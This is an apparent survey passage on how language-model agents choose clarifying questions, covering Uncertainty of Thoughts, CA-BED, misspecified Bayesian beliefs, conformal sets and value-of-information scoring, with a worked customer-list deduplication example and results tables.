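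The guarantee can fail when answers are noisy. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) finds that both generalised binary search and greedy information gain can then perform poorly if the agent measures information only about the decision it has to make. The questions about the top record show why, because the value of the second grows from nothing to 1 bit once the first has been answered. The paper proposes counting the pairs of possibilities that call for different actions and favouring questions that separate many of them. This example has four such pairs, and asking where the user adds new records leaves only one, so the question no longer looks worthless.

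### How Uncertainty of Thoughts works

Uncertainty of Thoughts, the method by Hu and colleagues, uses a language model to simulate several turns of questions and answers before each real question:

1. The model reads the conversation and the remaining interpretations, proposes three questions, and sorts the interpretations into "yes" and "no" groups for each.
2. Each question splits into two branches, one per answer, and each branch keeps only the matching interpretations.
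3. In every branch, the model proposes three follow-up questions and sorts the remaining interpretations again.
4. The simulation stops when the tree is three questions deep.
5. The algorithm rewards each simulated question for splitting its interpretations evenly and passes the rewards back to the first question.
6. The agent asks the first question with the highest expected total. After the real answer, it builds a new tree.

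The reward is the split score with a penalty for uneven splits:

> reward = split score ÷ (1 + |p_yes − p_no| / λ)

Here p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. A 25/75 split has a split score of 0.811 bits. With λ = 1, the algorithm divides this by 1.5, which gives a reward of 0.541. With λ = 0.4, the value Hu and colleagues used, the reward falls to 0.361. An even split keeps its full reward of 1.

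The penalty is meant to spread out the scores of competing questions, which were often too close together without it. It made little difference in the paper's own test with GPT-3.5, where average success on five datasets was 67.3% with the penalty and 66.5% without it. With the penalty, the rewards along a branch also no longer add up to the total fall in entropy, as plain information gains do.

To pass the rewards back, the algorithm adds them up along each path, weights the "yes" and "no" branches by their probabilities, and takes an unweighted average over the three follow-up questions. The unweighted average values a first question as if the agent would pick its next question at random, even though it would pick a good one.

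Suppose question A gains 1 bit, and the model simulates three follow-ups that gain 1, 0 and 0 bits. Question B gains 0.811 bits, and each of its follow-ups gains 0.9. Ignoring the penalty, adding the average follow-up gain gives A 1.33 bits and B 1.71, so the agent asks B. Adding the best follow-up gain instead gives A 2 bits and leaves B at 1.71, so the agent asks A.

Averaging nevertheless worked better in the experiments. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 71.2% of common objects, compared with 63.7% when using the best follow-up, and it was about 5 percentage points ahead on both MedDG diagnosis and troubleshooting. One possible reason is that the highest of several rough estimates is often too high. The same comparison with GPT-3.5 looks unreliable. Its figures for averaging are identical to the GPT-4 figures for a version of the method that needs less computation, on all four datasets the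 two tables share. Its 62.2% on common objects also conflicts with the 44.2% reported elsewhere for GPT-3.5.

### What Uncertainty of Thoughts achieved

Hu and colleagues tested the method with the full list of possible answers and with a list the model had to generate. For the tests with the full list, the table shows GPT-4's success rates in 2024 with direct prompting, the full method, and a pruned version that discards half the questions at each step.

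| Task | Direct prompting | Pruned | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, 111 common objects | 50.5 | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| 20 Questions, larger set of objects | 30.5 | 34.0 | 37.5 |
| Diagnosis (DX) | 91.3 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| Diagnosis (MedDG) | 72.3 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Troubleshooting | 43.7 | 63.2 | 67.3 |

Hu and colleagues' headline figure is a 38.1% average relative improvement over direct prompting. Across the 50 comparisons (five models on five datasets, with and without the list), the relative gains average 38.2%, while success rates rise by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Relative gains give more weight to tasks on which the model did badly with direct prompting. Mistral-Large's rise from 14.2% to 30.1% on troubleshooting is a relative gain of 112%, while GPT-4's rise from 91.3% to 97.0% on DX is a relative gain of 6%.

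Building a tree takes far more computation than direct prompting, so Hu and colleagues also compared methods that used similar numbers of tokens. The main comparison was with Tree of Thoughts, a search in which the model rates its own simulated questions, here with added advice to ask questions that halve the list of possibilities. At about 4,600 tokens, the pruned version of their method averaged 88.4% on the two diagnosis datasets, compared with 85.1% for Tree of Thoughts. At about 9,200 tokens, their full method reached 92.5%, compared with 86.7% for Tree of Thoughts with a tree one level deeper. This suggests that calculating the reward from how a question splits the possibilities works better than asking the model for a rating.

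These comparisons don't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of simply scoring questions. The closest evidence is a test of different planning depths. Planning one step ahead already performed strongly, and success rose gradually with two and three steps. Hu and colleagues stopped at three because of the cost. They attribute the one-step version's strong performance to the reward and the way the method selects questions.

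### Adding graded beliefs

Uncertainty of Thoughts deletes an interpretation as soon as an answer contradicts it. *CA-BED* plans ahead in a similar way but keeps every interpretation and lowers the probability of those the answer contradicts. For each simulated answer, a language model estimates how likely that answer is under each interpretation, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.

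The agent also gives these estimates only partial weight. It multiplies each probability by 0.7 and adds 0.3, so an answer with an estimated probability of 0 gets a value of 0.3, and one with an estimated probability of 1 keeps a value of 1. If a user replies "email" to question A, interpretations 5 to 8 keep a combined weight of 23%, so the conversation can still recover if the user misread the question.

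At the end of each branch, the reward is the total fall in entropy since the start of the conversation. Like Uncertainty of Thoughts, *CA-BED* averages over possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, but it uses the value of the best follow-up question rather than the average value of all of them. The agent considers three questions at each point, looks two steps further, and stops asking when one interpretation reaches 80% probability.

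The caution makes conversations longer. For the customer list, one answer to each of the three single-choice questions would identify the interpretation if the agent fully trusted the answers. With these settings, the agent would be only 46% sure after those three answers. Reaching 80% would take seven answers, assuming that answers to repeated questions are independent evidence.

The researchers tested the method on the same 111 common objects and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both the questioner and the answerer. Their version of Uncertainty of Thoughts is CA-BED with fixed answers and two steps of lookahead instead of three. They also ran this version with CA-BED's partial trust in answers and its stopping rule.

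| Method | Murder mysteries solved (%) | Objects identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 27.6 | 57.7 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, fixed answers | 29.0 | 60.4 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, partial trust | 33.0 | 90.1 |
| CA-BED | 46.0 | 82.9 |
| CA-BED, multiple-choice questions | 38.0 | 89.2 |

CA-BED beat direct prompting by an average of 21.8 percentage points and took 1.8 more turns. The *CA-BED* abstract on a conference website gives different figures, a 25% improvement with conversations 10.25% shorter, so the results changed between versions.

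On the objects, partial trust alone raised Uncertainty of Thoughts' score by almost 30 points, to slightly above CA-BED's. Both versions planned equally far ahead, so depth can't explain the increase. CA-BED's lead on the mysteries, 46% to 33%, suggests that graded probabilities help when evidence is ambiguous, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. With two other models asking the questions, CA-BED also did better on the objects, by 4 and 7 points.

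In another test, a reasoning model read each finished conversation and tried to name the answer. It was right for 94.9% of the mysteries after direct prompting but only 43.0% after CA-BED. For the objects, the figures were 94.6% and 85.6%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the directly prompted model often guesses outright, which makes its transcripts easier to interpret. Even so, the result is no evidence that planned questions draw out more information, and it suggests that the directly prompted model often failed to use the information it had gathered.

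### How the tree grows

With three questions per step and two answers each, every step multiplies the number of branches by six. A tree three questions deep has 216 endpoints, and the model must propose new questions at 43 points. Choudhury and colleagues' agent considers 15 yes/no questions each turn, which already requires 225 predicted answers. If the agent wrote new questions and refilled its list in every branch, looking a second question ahead would add 6,750 predictions, and a third would add another 202,500.

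Much of this computation comes from writing new questions. If the agent keeps to its original 15, the first 225 predictions are enough for any depth, and the rest of the planning is arithmetic, because a predicted answer depends only on the question and the interpretation. *CA-BED* stores its predictions for this reason and reuses them across branches and games. But an agent with a fixed list can't write a follow-up question to suit a particular answer.

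Pruning shrinks the tree by dropping unpromising questions early. The pruned version of Uncertainty of Thoughts keeps the half with the highest immediate rewards at each step. This cut token use by about half and lowered GPT-4's success by 3.5 to 9 points, depending on the task. Pruning by immediate reward can discard the questions lookahead is meant to find, those whose value appears only in later steps. An agent that prunes this way would drop the question about where the user adds new records before finding out how useful it was.

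An agent can instead consider every possible first question but only one follow-up after each answer, which is called rollout. With 15 yes/no questions and a depth of three, rollout has 120 endpoints instead of 27,000. In Sengupta's artificial tests with noisy answers, a rollout that chose follow-ups by a one-step score came very close to exact three-step search with about a twelfth of the work.

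Monte Carlo tree search also samples possible conversations instead of listing them all. Wang and colleagues apply it to the questions with the highest one-step scores and simulate several continuations of each, choosing follow-up questions greedily. They report that it can find better long-term strategies but requires more computation. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) expands only selected parts of the tree and learns from lines of questioning that succeeded in earlier conversations.

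### Whether lookahead beats a good one-step score

Nobody has convincingly shown that planning several questions ahead helps when language models write the clarifying questions. The right test would give two agents the same interpretations, candidate questions and answer model, and let only one plan beyond the next question. Hu and colleagues come closest by comparing planning depths, but their one-step score assumes fixed answers. *CA-BED* reports no version that looks only one question ahead. Neither study includes a score like that of Choudhury and colleagues, which allows for uncertain answers without planning ahead.

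Lookahead clearly helps in tasks designed to need it. Sengupta tested several tasks in which one question reveals where the useful information is, and deeper search beat shallower search. On nine real datasets, including medical records and handwritten digits, looking three questions ahead beat looking two ahead by only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could be chance. Kriz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on rewards covering several turns. The benefit was large in a task built around a question that shows where to look, and smaller in open-ended questioning.

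The best evidence for planning further ahead in 20 Questions also comes from Sengupta. Two language models each wrote a fixed bank of 32 yes/no questions and supplied the answers. In the first experiment, the agent had seven questions to identify one of the 111 common objects. Seven perfect answers can separate at most 128 objects, so the agent could hardly waste a question. In a repeat with new questions and 188 items, agents looking three questions ahead identified 3.7 and 4.5 percentage points more items than agents looking two ahead, depending on the model. Both gains were larger than chance would explain. But the agents planned to maximise correct guesses, and neither used a one-step information score.

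*Project Hermes* (2026) compares greedy selection with three-step lookahead in a system that asks people about unusual readings from wearable health devices. On synthetic data, greedy selection achieved 94% of the information gain of lookahead and took one or two seconds per question instead of more than 30. The percentage may not carry over to real conversations.

On this evidence, improving the answer model and the candidate questions is a better first use of computation than searching a deeper tree. In the customer example, the agent chose F only because it had split question C into two. With the original C on its list, a greedy agent would ask C first, gaining 2 bits, then ask A and identify what the user wants in two turns.

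## When the user's true intent is not among the candidates

Suppose the user with the customer list wants to mail one catalogue to each household. Any two records with the same postal address are then duplicates, even if the names differ. None of the eight interpretations matches records this way. Question A only offers a choice between matching by email and matching by name and address, and the user picks the second because it at least includes the address.

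The agent rules out interpretations 1 to 4, and the entropy of its belief falls from 3 bits to 2. The answer to question C, about which record to keep and whether to merge, then reduces the entropy to zero. The agent is now certain, but it has assigned the household reading a probability of zero throughout. Interpretations 5 to 8 keep both spouses' records, so the married couple will receive two catalogues.

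Entropy measures how concentrated the agent's belief is among the listed candidates, so a drop in entropy doesn't show that the agent is any closer to being right. Bayes' rule can't recover an intent missing from the list either, because it multiplies each intent's weight by a probability, and the missing intent's weight of zero stays at zero.

### Which wrong interpretation wins

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a Bayesian belief changes as observations accumulate under a wrong model. Under certain conditions, the belief becomes confined to a set of possibilities, but the set may have several members and the belief may never settle within it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the belief concentrates near the available possibilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence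 from the truth. For a clarifying agent, this divergence measures how much worse, in bits on average, an interpretation predicts the user's answers than a perfect predictor would. The belief therefore moves towards whichever listed interpretation predicts the answers best, even if it predicts them badly.

Suppose the agent in the example shows the user pairs of records and asks whether each pair belongs to the same customer. Its answer model assumes that one in ten of the user's answers is wrong.

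| Pair of records | Email interpretations predict | Name-and-address interpretations predict | Household user says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who share an email address | Yes | No | Yes |
| One person with two email addresses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two flatmates with separate email addresses | No | No | Yes |

An interpretation that gives the user's answer a probability of 0.9 is 0.15 bits from the truth on that question, while one that gives it 0.1 is 3.32 bits away. Each "yes" about a couple multiplies the odds of email matching by nine, and each "yes" about a person with two addresses divides them by nine. Even though the user answers truthfully every time, the agent is 98.8% sure of email matching after three questions about couples and one about a person with two addresses, but 98.8% sure of name and address after one question about a couple and three about people with two addresses.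 If the agent kept choosing between these two kinds of pair at random, its belief could swing back and forth indefinitely, which is the failure to settle that Berk described.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends the theory to agents that choose their own actions. It shows that the agent's belief concentrates on the models that are closest to the truth given how often the agent has taken each action. The belief also influences the next action, so early choices can shape what the agent ends up believing. These are long-run results, and a clarifying conversation is short, but the example shows that four questions can be enough when the answer model assumes few errors.

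### What this means for choosing questions

Only the question about the flatmates, out of the three, would expose the missing interpretation. All eight interpretations predict the same answer to it, so its expected information gain is zero, and an agent that chooses questions by this score will never ask it.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* addresses a related problem, in which a wrong model favours experiments that turn out to be less informative than it predicted. It treats the choice of experiment as a game. The experimenter chooses an experiment, and an imaginary opponent then distorts the model's predictions, within a fixed limit, to make that experiment as uninformative as possible. The best experiment is the one that remains most informative in this worst case. A clarifying agent could use this approach to avoid questions whose scores depend on fragile predictions. It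 wouldn't make the agent ask about the flatmates, though, because the agent already expects to gain nothing from that question, and the worst-case gain can't be higher than the expected gain.

Choosing informative questions can also worsen the effect of a wrong model. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a learner that fits a straight line to data from a curve. The line is a tolerable compromise if the data cover the whole range, but if they come from only one part of it, the line fits that part and predicts badly elsewhere. A learner that fits the right kind of curve doesn't have this problem, even with the restricted data. Selecting data for their information value tends to restrict them in this way.

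In their simulations, the bias was worse when the model was further from the truth and milder when the model assumed noisier observations. The same patterns appeared in a simulated experiment on learning preferences. A clarifying agent therefore has reason to assume a high error rate. If it assumed 30% instead of 10%, then after seeing the three couples and the person with two addresses, it would be 84% sure of email matching instead of 98.8%. It would still be wrong, but it would be more likely to keep asking questions.

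Other researchers have changed how questions are scored or how beliefs are updated. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) trace a misspecified model's errors to unrepresentative data and a separate effect that can amplify or reduce error. They design a selection score to limit these errors. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) updates beliefs with a loss function instead of the model's usual probabilities. It reports results about as good as the standard method's when the model is right and usually better when the model is wrong.

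The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes a proposal by Overstall and McGree to use two models, one to predict the results of an experiment and another to learn from them. A clarifying agent could predict replies by asking a language model what users in general would say, then score each question by how much the reply would shift its belief about the eight interpretations. But the flatmates question would still score zero, because neither answer would shift that belief. All of this work concerns statistical models, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

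### The cost of not knowing the possibilities

Hu and colleagues' tests of Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans questions with a tree search, give a rough idea of how much an incomplete list lowers the success rate. The model starts with the full list of possible answers in the closed-set version, while in the open-set version it writes its own list and revises it during the conversation. The table shows GPT-4's success rates in both versions and with direct prompting.

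| Task | Uncertainty of Thoughts, own list | Uncertainty of Thoughts, full list | Direct prompting, no list | Direct prompting, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 55.3 | 71.2 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| Larger set of objects | 28.0 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| Diagnosis (DX) | 49.1 | 97.0 | 44.2 | 91.3 |
| Diagnosis (MedDG) | 67.4 | 88.0 | 45.7 | 72.3 |
| Troubleshooting | 43.5 | 67.3 | 38.4 | 43.7 |

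The largest drop, 48 points on DX, is weak evidence about question scoring. DX has only five diseases, so the list turns the diagnosis into a multiple-choice question. Direct prompting, which doesn't score questions, gained 47 points from the same list.

The common objects are better evidence, because the list raised the success rate by 16 points with Uncertainty of Thoughts and only 2 with direct prompting. But the comparison also changes the number of scored questions, because in the open-set version Hu and colleagues used direct prompting for the first three questions to gather some information. The loss from not having the list also depends on how well the model can write its own. Claude 3 Opus identified 66.7% of the common objects with the full list and 63.1% with its own.

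### Rewriting the list after each answer

An agent that rewrites its list of candidates can recover from an early omission. With GPT-4o, Choudhury and colleagues' agent identified 93 of the 100 animals while listing only about 15 at a time.

Guessing when only one candidate remains also guards against false certainty, because if the user says "no", the agent goes back to look for others. With the customer list, the agent could do the same by describing the full procedure before running it. The household user might approve a description that mentions name and address without thinking of couples, so it would be safer to show a few of the records that would remain.

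Rewriting fails if the model can't generate the right interpretation, and prompting for variety helps only up to a point. The answer to question A makes that interpretation harder to generate, because the conversation now includes the user's choice of matching by name and address, which steers the model towards variations on that rule. If the model does suggest matching by household, the filter will still reject the suggestion unless the answer model predicts that a user who wants household matching might well choose name and address when given only two options.

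Choudhury and colleagues ran tests in which one model asked the questions and a different model answered them, which they describe as a form of misspecification. Those tests don't show what happens when the user's intent never appears on the list of candidates.

### Letting the user reject every option

Adding "neither" to question A would let the household user reject both answers. The option doesn't raise the question's expected information gain, because a user who holds any of the eight interpretations has no reason to choose it. An agent that compares versions of A by this measure would not favor including the option, so the developer has to require it.

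The agent must also distinguish a reply that rejects every interpretation on its list from an ordinary answer. Six of the eight interpretations predict "something else" in reply to question F, which describes two complete procedures, so that reply doesn't suggest that the right interpretation is missing. The same goes for "none of the above" in the film questions, since a profile of someone who watches only documentaries would predict that answer to a question about horror and comedy. But no listed interpretation predicts "neither" in reply to question A, so the agent should follow that reply with an open question, such as "How do you decide that two records are the same customer?"

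Some household users will choose name and address anyway because it seems close enough, so the option helps only those who notice that it isn't what they want.

### Giving the unknown its own weight

The agent can add a catch-all interpretation that means "something not on this list". Suppose it has a weight of 0.1 and the eight others share the remaining 0.9. The agent expects a user with an unlisted intent to answer "neither" with a probability of 0.5. For everyone else, it allows a probability of 0.02 for slips. After the reply "neither", Bayes' rule gives:

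> weight of the catch-all = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.05 ÷ 0.068 = 0.735

The agent now has good reason to stop refining the eight interpretations and look for others. When it finds one, such as matching by household, it can give that interpretation some of the catch-all's weight.

The catch-all also gives the flatmates question some value. If "yes" has the same two probabilities as "neither", the question gains 0.13 bits instead of zero. This is still far less than question A gains, so the agent may never ask it.

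The result depends on numbers that are hard to justify. With a starting weight of 0.01, the reply "neither" would raise the catch-all only to 0.20. The best guide to the starting weight would be records of how often earlier users turned out to want something unlisted. The answer model also needs guessed probabilities for such users, because it can't simulate someone whose wishes it can't describe. If the agent assumes that such a user would give each of the other two replies a quarter of the time, "name and address" lowers the catch-all's weight from 0.1 to 0.054. So a household user who settles for the nearest option would make the agent more confident in its list.

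Entropy is also misleading here because it counts the catch-all as a single possibility. In the worked case, the reply "neither" lowers entropy from 3.17 bits to 1.63, even though the agent has just learned that it probably doesn't know how to match the records. If the agent stops asking questions once one interpretation is probable enough, the stopping rule must therefore exclude the catch-all.

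### Raising an alarm

An agent can also watch for replies that are unlikely under every interpretation. Suppose it happens to ask about the flatmates and the user says they are the same customer. With a 10% error rate, this answer has a probability of 0.1 under all eight interpretations, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief unchanged. To notice the problem, the agent must record the reply's average probability before it rescales the weights.

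A single unlikely reply is weak evidence that the user's intent is missing from the list. Suppose each question has a 10% chance of drawing an unlikely reply from a user whose intent is on the list, and these errors are independent. If the agent raised an alarm at every such reply, five questions would produce at least one false alarm for 41% of these users. Two such replies have a joint probability of only 1%, so it makes sense to add up the evidence over several turns. Typed replies need a different threshold because the exact wording of any sentence is improbable. The agent can compare the reply's probability with those of replies it has simulated from the listed interpretations.

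An alarm cannot detect that the user's true intent is missing from the candidates if the agent asks only questions whose answers would look normal anyway. The household user's reply to the original question A had a probability of 0.5, so it was not surprising. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a score for how well an experiment can detect that the model is wrong, and demonstrates it on models of a spring system and an F-16 aircraft. An agent that occasionally used such a score to choose a question would have a reason to ask about the flatmates.

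### Lists that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide how many interpretations to keep. For a 90% success rate, the agent could take 99 past requests for which it knows what the user wanted and look up the probability it gave to each true intent. For a new request, it keeps every interpretation with a probability above the tenth-lowest of these. This list, called a conformal set, contains the true intent at least 90% of the time, even if the agent's probabilities are badly overconfident. The guarantee is an average over requests, and it holds only if the new requests resemble the past ones.

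A conformal set can't include an interpretation the agent never generated. If 20 of the 99 past users wanted something the agent hadn't listed, even its whole list would contain the true intent only about 80% of the time, and no threshold could raise that to 90%. Calibration would at least show how often the list omits the true intent.

In *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction*, the system asks a question if more than five images remain in the conformal set. It chooses the question with the highest expected information gain and asks at most three per search. It sets separate thresholds for different kinds of query, because a single threshold can meet its target on average and still miss it for the hardest kinds. All the paper's results tables are labelled "placeholder", so their figures aren't evidence that the method works. The paper also claims that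 its guarantee still holds after each answer, but it describes calibrating only on initial queries.

Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) address that difficulty more directly in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*. Their agent asks the question expected to leave the smallest conformal set. They justify this by showing that the set's expected size puts an upper limit on entropy. They calibrate a separate threshold for each number of questions asked, using randomly sampled conversations because a guarantee for the questions the agent actually chooses would need far too much data. Their printed formula for the threshold appears to contain an error. With 99 past cases and a 90% target, it selects the 90th-lowest probability instead of the tenth-lowest, so the set would contain the truth only about 10% of the time.

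In a test on 20 Questions with 20 known animals, using Llama-3.1-8B and free-text answers, the questioner identified 83% of the animals with this method and 65% when it chose questions by entropy. With yes/no answers, the figures were 37% and 31%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The candidate sets didn't always contain the truth as often as intended. With a fixed bank of questions, they came close to a 99% target but fell short of a 95% one.

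Chan and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice medical questions. It beat the entropy version in internal medicine and paediatrics but only matched it in neurology, where they had just 36 calibration cases and the sets left out the right answer too often. The right answer was always one of the 20 animals or four medical options, so these experiments test a remedy for overconfidence but don't test what happens when the user's intent is not among the candidates.

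### Users who have not decided what they want

An intent can also be missing because the user hasn't formed one, for example about merging fields. Clarification experiments usually avoid this by giving each simulated user a fixed target or profile. The theory of wrong models makes a similar assumption. Sloman and colleagues, for example, assume that answers to the same question always come from the same distribution, which isn't true of a user who makes up their mind during the conversation.

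Suppose half of users already know whether they want to merge or delete, split evenly between the two, and the other half choose whichever option the question mentions first. If the question mentions merging first, 75% of users will say "merge", but only a third of those wanted it beforehand. The agent's answer model treats every "merge" as evidence that the user already wanted to merge. If the users are happy with their choice, the question was still useful because it helped them decide. If they would have said "delete" had that option come first, the reply mostly reflects the wording.

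Developers can estimate how common this is by reversing the options for some users. In the example, the share who say "merge" would fall from 75% to 25%, and the 50-point difference is the share who had no settled view. With an individual user, the agent can offer "no preference" as a reply and include a matching interpretation, so that it doesn't mistake an honest answer for an error. It could then merge the fields and keep a copy of the original file so the user can decide later.

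A question can also change an intent that seemed settled. A user who has already chosen to match by email may see the example of the married couple and realise that one catalogue per household would be better. The agent then has to accept an interpretation that conflicts with an earlier, sincere answer, but a filter that checks every new interpretation against the whole conversation may reject it. When the user appears to have changed their mind, the agent should therefore ask which answer still holds and drop the other from the check.

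## Scoring questions by their effect on the final result

Even when the correct interpretation is on the agent's list, narrowing the list may not improve what the user gets. Suppose that two records in this file share an email address exactly when they share a name and postal address. Both definitions of a duplicate then pick out the same records. Asking question A, about how to match records, still gains 1 bit of information, but the agent would produce the same file whatever the user replied.

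Information gain also ignores how serious a mistake would be, so asking which record to keep and asking whether to merge or delete the other records' fields both score 1 bit. Suppose keeping the wrong record has a loss of 1, while the wrong choice about the fields has a loss of 10, because wrongly deleting them removes phone numbers and wrongly merging them brings back outdated ones. An agent that guesses has a 50% chance of being wrong on each, so asking reduces its expected loss by 0.5 for the record and by 5 for the fields.

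### Measuring uncertainty about outputs

One alternative is to measure uncertainty about the result, as Choudhury and colleagues suggest for code. For the customer list, the agent would run all eight procedures on copies of the file, group identical results and add up the probabilities in each group. The score is then:

> output information gain = entropy of the outputs now − average entropy of the outputs after the answer

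The eight procedures produce only four different files, all equally likely, so the output has 2 bits of entropy. The answer to question A leaves the four files equally likely and provides no information about the output, while the answer to question C settles both other choices and provides 2 bits.

The split score doesn't work here. It gives question A 1 bit because each interpretation determines one answer. But the output doesn't determine the answer, since half the users who want a particular file would say "email" and half would say "name and address". Knowing the output therefore leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the answer, and subtracting that bit from the split score gives the correct gain of zero.

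This score still treats all differences between outputs as equal, so a difference of one phone number between two files counts as much as a difference in every record.

### CLAIM

*CLAIM* applies output entropy to general requests, where the outputs are written answers. It uses the score to build training data:

1. Five different language models answer the user's query. The system groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups.
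2. If the query seems to need clarification, another call to a language model writes a candidate question and a simulated reply. The system does this three times.
3. The five models answer the query again with each question's simulated reply added.
4. The system picks the question with the largest fall in entropy and adds it to the training data.

A model with 8 billion parameters then learns from these examples and asks its own questions without any scoring.

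Each question gets only one simulated reply, so its score measures the gain from that reply, not the expected gain. For example, question B asks whether interpretation 1 is right. With eight different outputs, its expected gain is only 0.544 bits, but if the simulated user said "yes", it would score 3 bits and beat C, which gains 2 bits whatever the answer. The same call writes both the question and the reply, so the model can pair a narrow question with a "yes" that raises its score. Choosing the highest of three such scores favours questions that got lucky replies. Averaging the scores from five simulated replies per question would reduce this problem, but it would take 75 second-round answers per query instead of 15.

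The score is also coarse. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, from all the same to all different, so candidate questions are likely to tie.

The five models can also disagree because some of them are wrong. On one test set, their disagreement flagged 78% of queries as needing clarification, although the dataset labels only 62% that way. Repeated answers from a single model can flag too few queries. On IN3, a set of mostly vague task instructions, they flagged 34%, compared with 73% for the five models and 88% in the labels. *CLAIM* therefore has a language model judge separately whether a query is complete, and another model resolves any conflict between that judgment and the entropy measure. The two conflicted on 52% of the training queries.

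Even this rough score improved the training data. The table shows how often a trained model asked about the missing detail specified in the dataset, as judged by another language model. Both versions had only supervised training.

| Test set | Questions chosen without the score (%) | Questions chosen with the score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ClariLM | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| IN3 | 50.5 | 71.6 |
| CLAMBER | 45.0 | 62.3 |

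The experiment didn't include a version that averaged over several replies, so it's unclear how much accuracy is lost by using only one. It also measured what the question was about, not whether the user's reply led to a better answer.

### The value of information

The other alternative scores a question by how much it should improve the agent's best available action. Decision theorists call this the value of information:

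> value of a question = average, over the answers, of the best expected reward after the answer − best expected reward now

The agent finds the best expected reward by averaging each action's reward over its belief and taking the highest average. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, picks the question with the highest net value, and has the agent act instead of asking if no net value is positive. If the penalty is the same for every question, it doesn't affect which question is best, only whether the agent asks it.

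The table compares the three scores for the customer list, using the losses above and assuming that both definitions of a duplicate give the same file. If the agent asks nothing, its expected loss is 5.5.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Output information gain (bits) | Value (reduction in expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: how to match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Which record to keep | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
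| Merge or delete | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B: is it interpretation 1? | 0.544 | 0.294 | 1.375 |
| C: which record, and merge or delete | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |

Question B yields less information than asking which record to keep, but it has a higher value because its answer also gives information about the fields. If each question carries a penalty of 1 and the agent has only the three single-choice questions, it asks about the fields, for a net value of 4, and then acts, because the record question is worth only 0.5. An agent that keeps asking as long as a question yields at least half a bit would ask all three.

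A question's value also depends on what the agent would do without asking. Suppose the loss from a wrong deletion is still 10, but the loss from a wrong merge is only 1. The agent would merge by default, with an expected loss of 0.5, so the question about fields is worth 0.5 instead of 5. Keeping a backup has a similar effect because it makes deletion easier to reverse.

The agent's expected regret is how much worse it expects to do by acting now than it would if it knew what the user wanted. Here that is 5.5, so no question can be worth more than 5.5. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to study when people ask for clarification and when they act.

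If the agent's probabilities are consistent and it always picks the best action, a free question never has a negative value, because the agent can ignore the answer. But a real agent may misuse the answer, so *CLEAT* (2026) compares the agent's actual performance with and without a question. It trains the agent together with the component that estimates this difference, because the value of an answer changes as the agent gets better at using it. CIGAsk's training reward is based on how much a reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so it also depends on the model's ability to use the reply.

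### How REVOIR estimates the value of a question

REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses a language model for each part of this calculation. When it answers ambiguous factual questions, each turn works as follows:

1. The model lists five interpretations and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It writes the answer it would give now and scores it against each interpretation. The average, weighted by the belief, is the expected reward of acting.
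3. It proposes five questions and simulates one reply per interpretation to each.
4. After each simulated reply, it updates the belief, writes a new answer and scores that. The weighted average over the replies is the expected reward of asking.
5. It subtracts a cost for long messages, then asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now.

Unlike *CLAIM*, REVOIR averages over replies from different interpretations. Its answer model uses a different prompt from the experiment's user simulator, and usually a different language model. The reward estimate is less reliable because the agent has no correct answer to compare with. It can check whether its answer addresses an interpretation but can't reliably check the facts, so a fluent but false answer could score well.

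REVOIR's score reduces to expected information gain under three conditions:

- The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true interpretation.
- Messages cost nothing.
- Acting brings no new information, such as a correction from the user.

This reward is the logarithmic score used to evaluate forecasts, and its average improvement after an answer equals the expected information gain. It rewards the agent for being confident in the right interpretation, regardless of what the agent then does for the user.

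### What REVOIR's tests found

The researchers used this result to build REIGN, a version of REVOIR that scores questions by information gain and still subtracts a penalty for messages. They compared the two on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. In one example, a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

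The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. In one version of the test, the agent's first answer ended the conversation. In the other, the user could correct it, and the count includes corrections. The figures for REVOIR and REIGN are averages over seven settings of the message cost.

| Method | Questions, no corrections | Answer score | Questions and corrections | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
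| REVOIR | 4.2 | 0.546 | 3.3 | 0.566 |
| REIGN (information gain) | 6.3 | 0.531 | 7.7 | 0.564 |
| Prompting with brief reasoning | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

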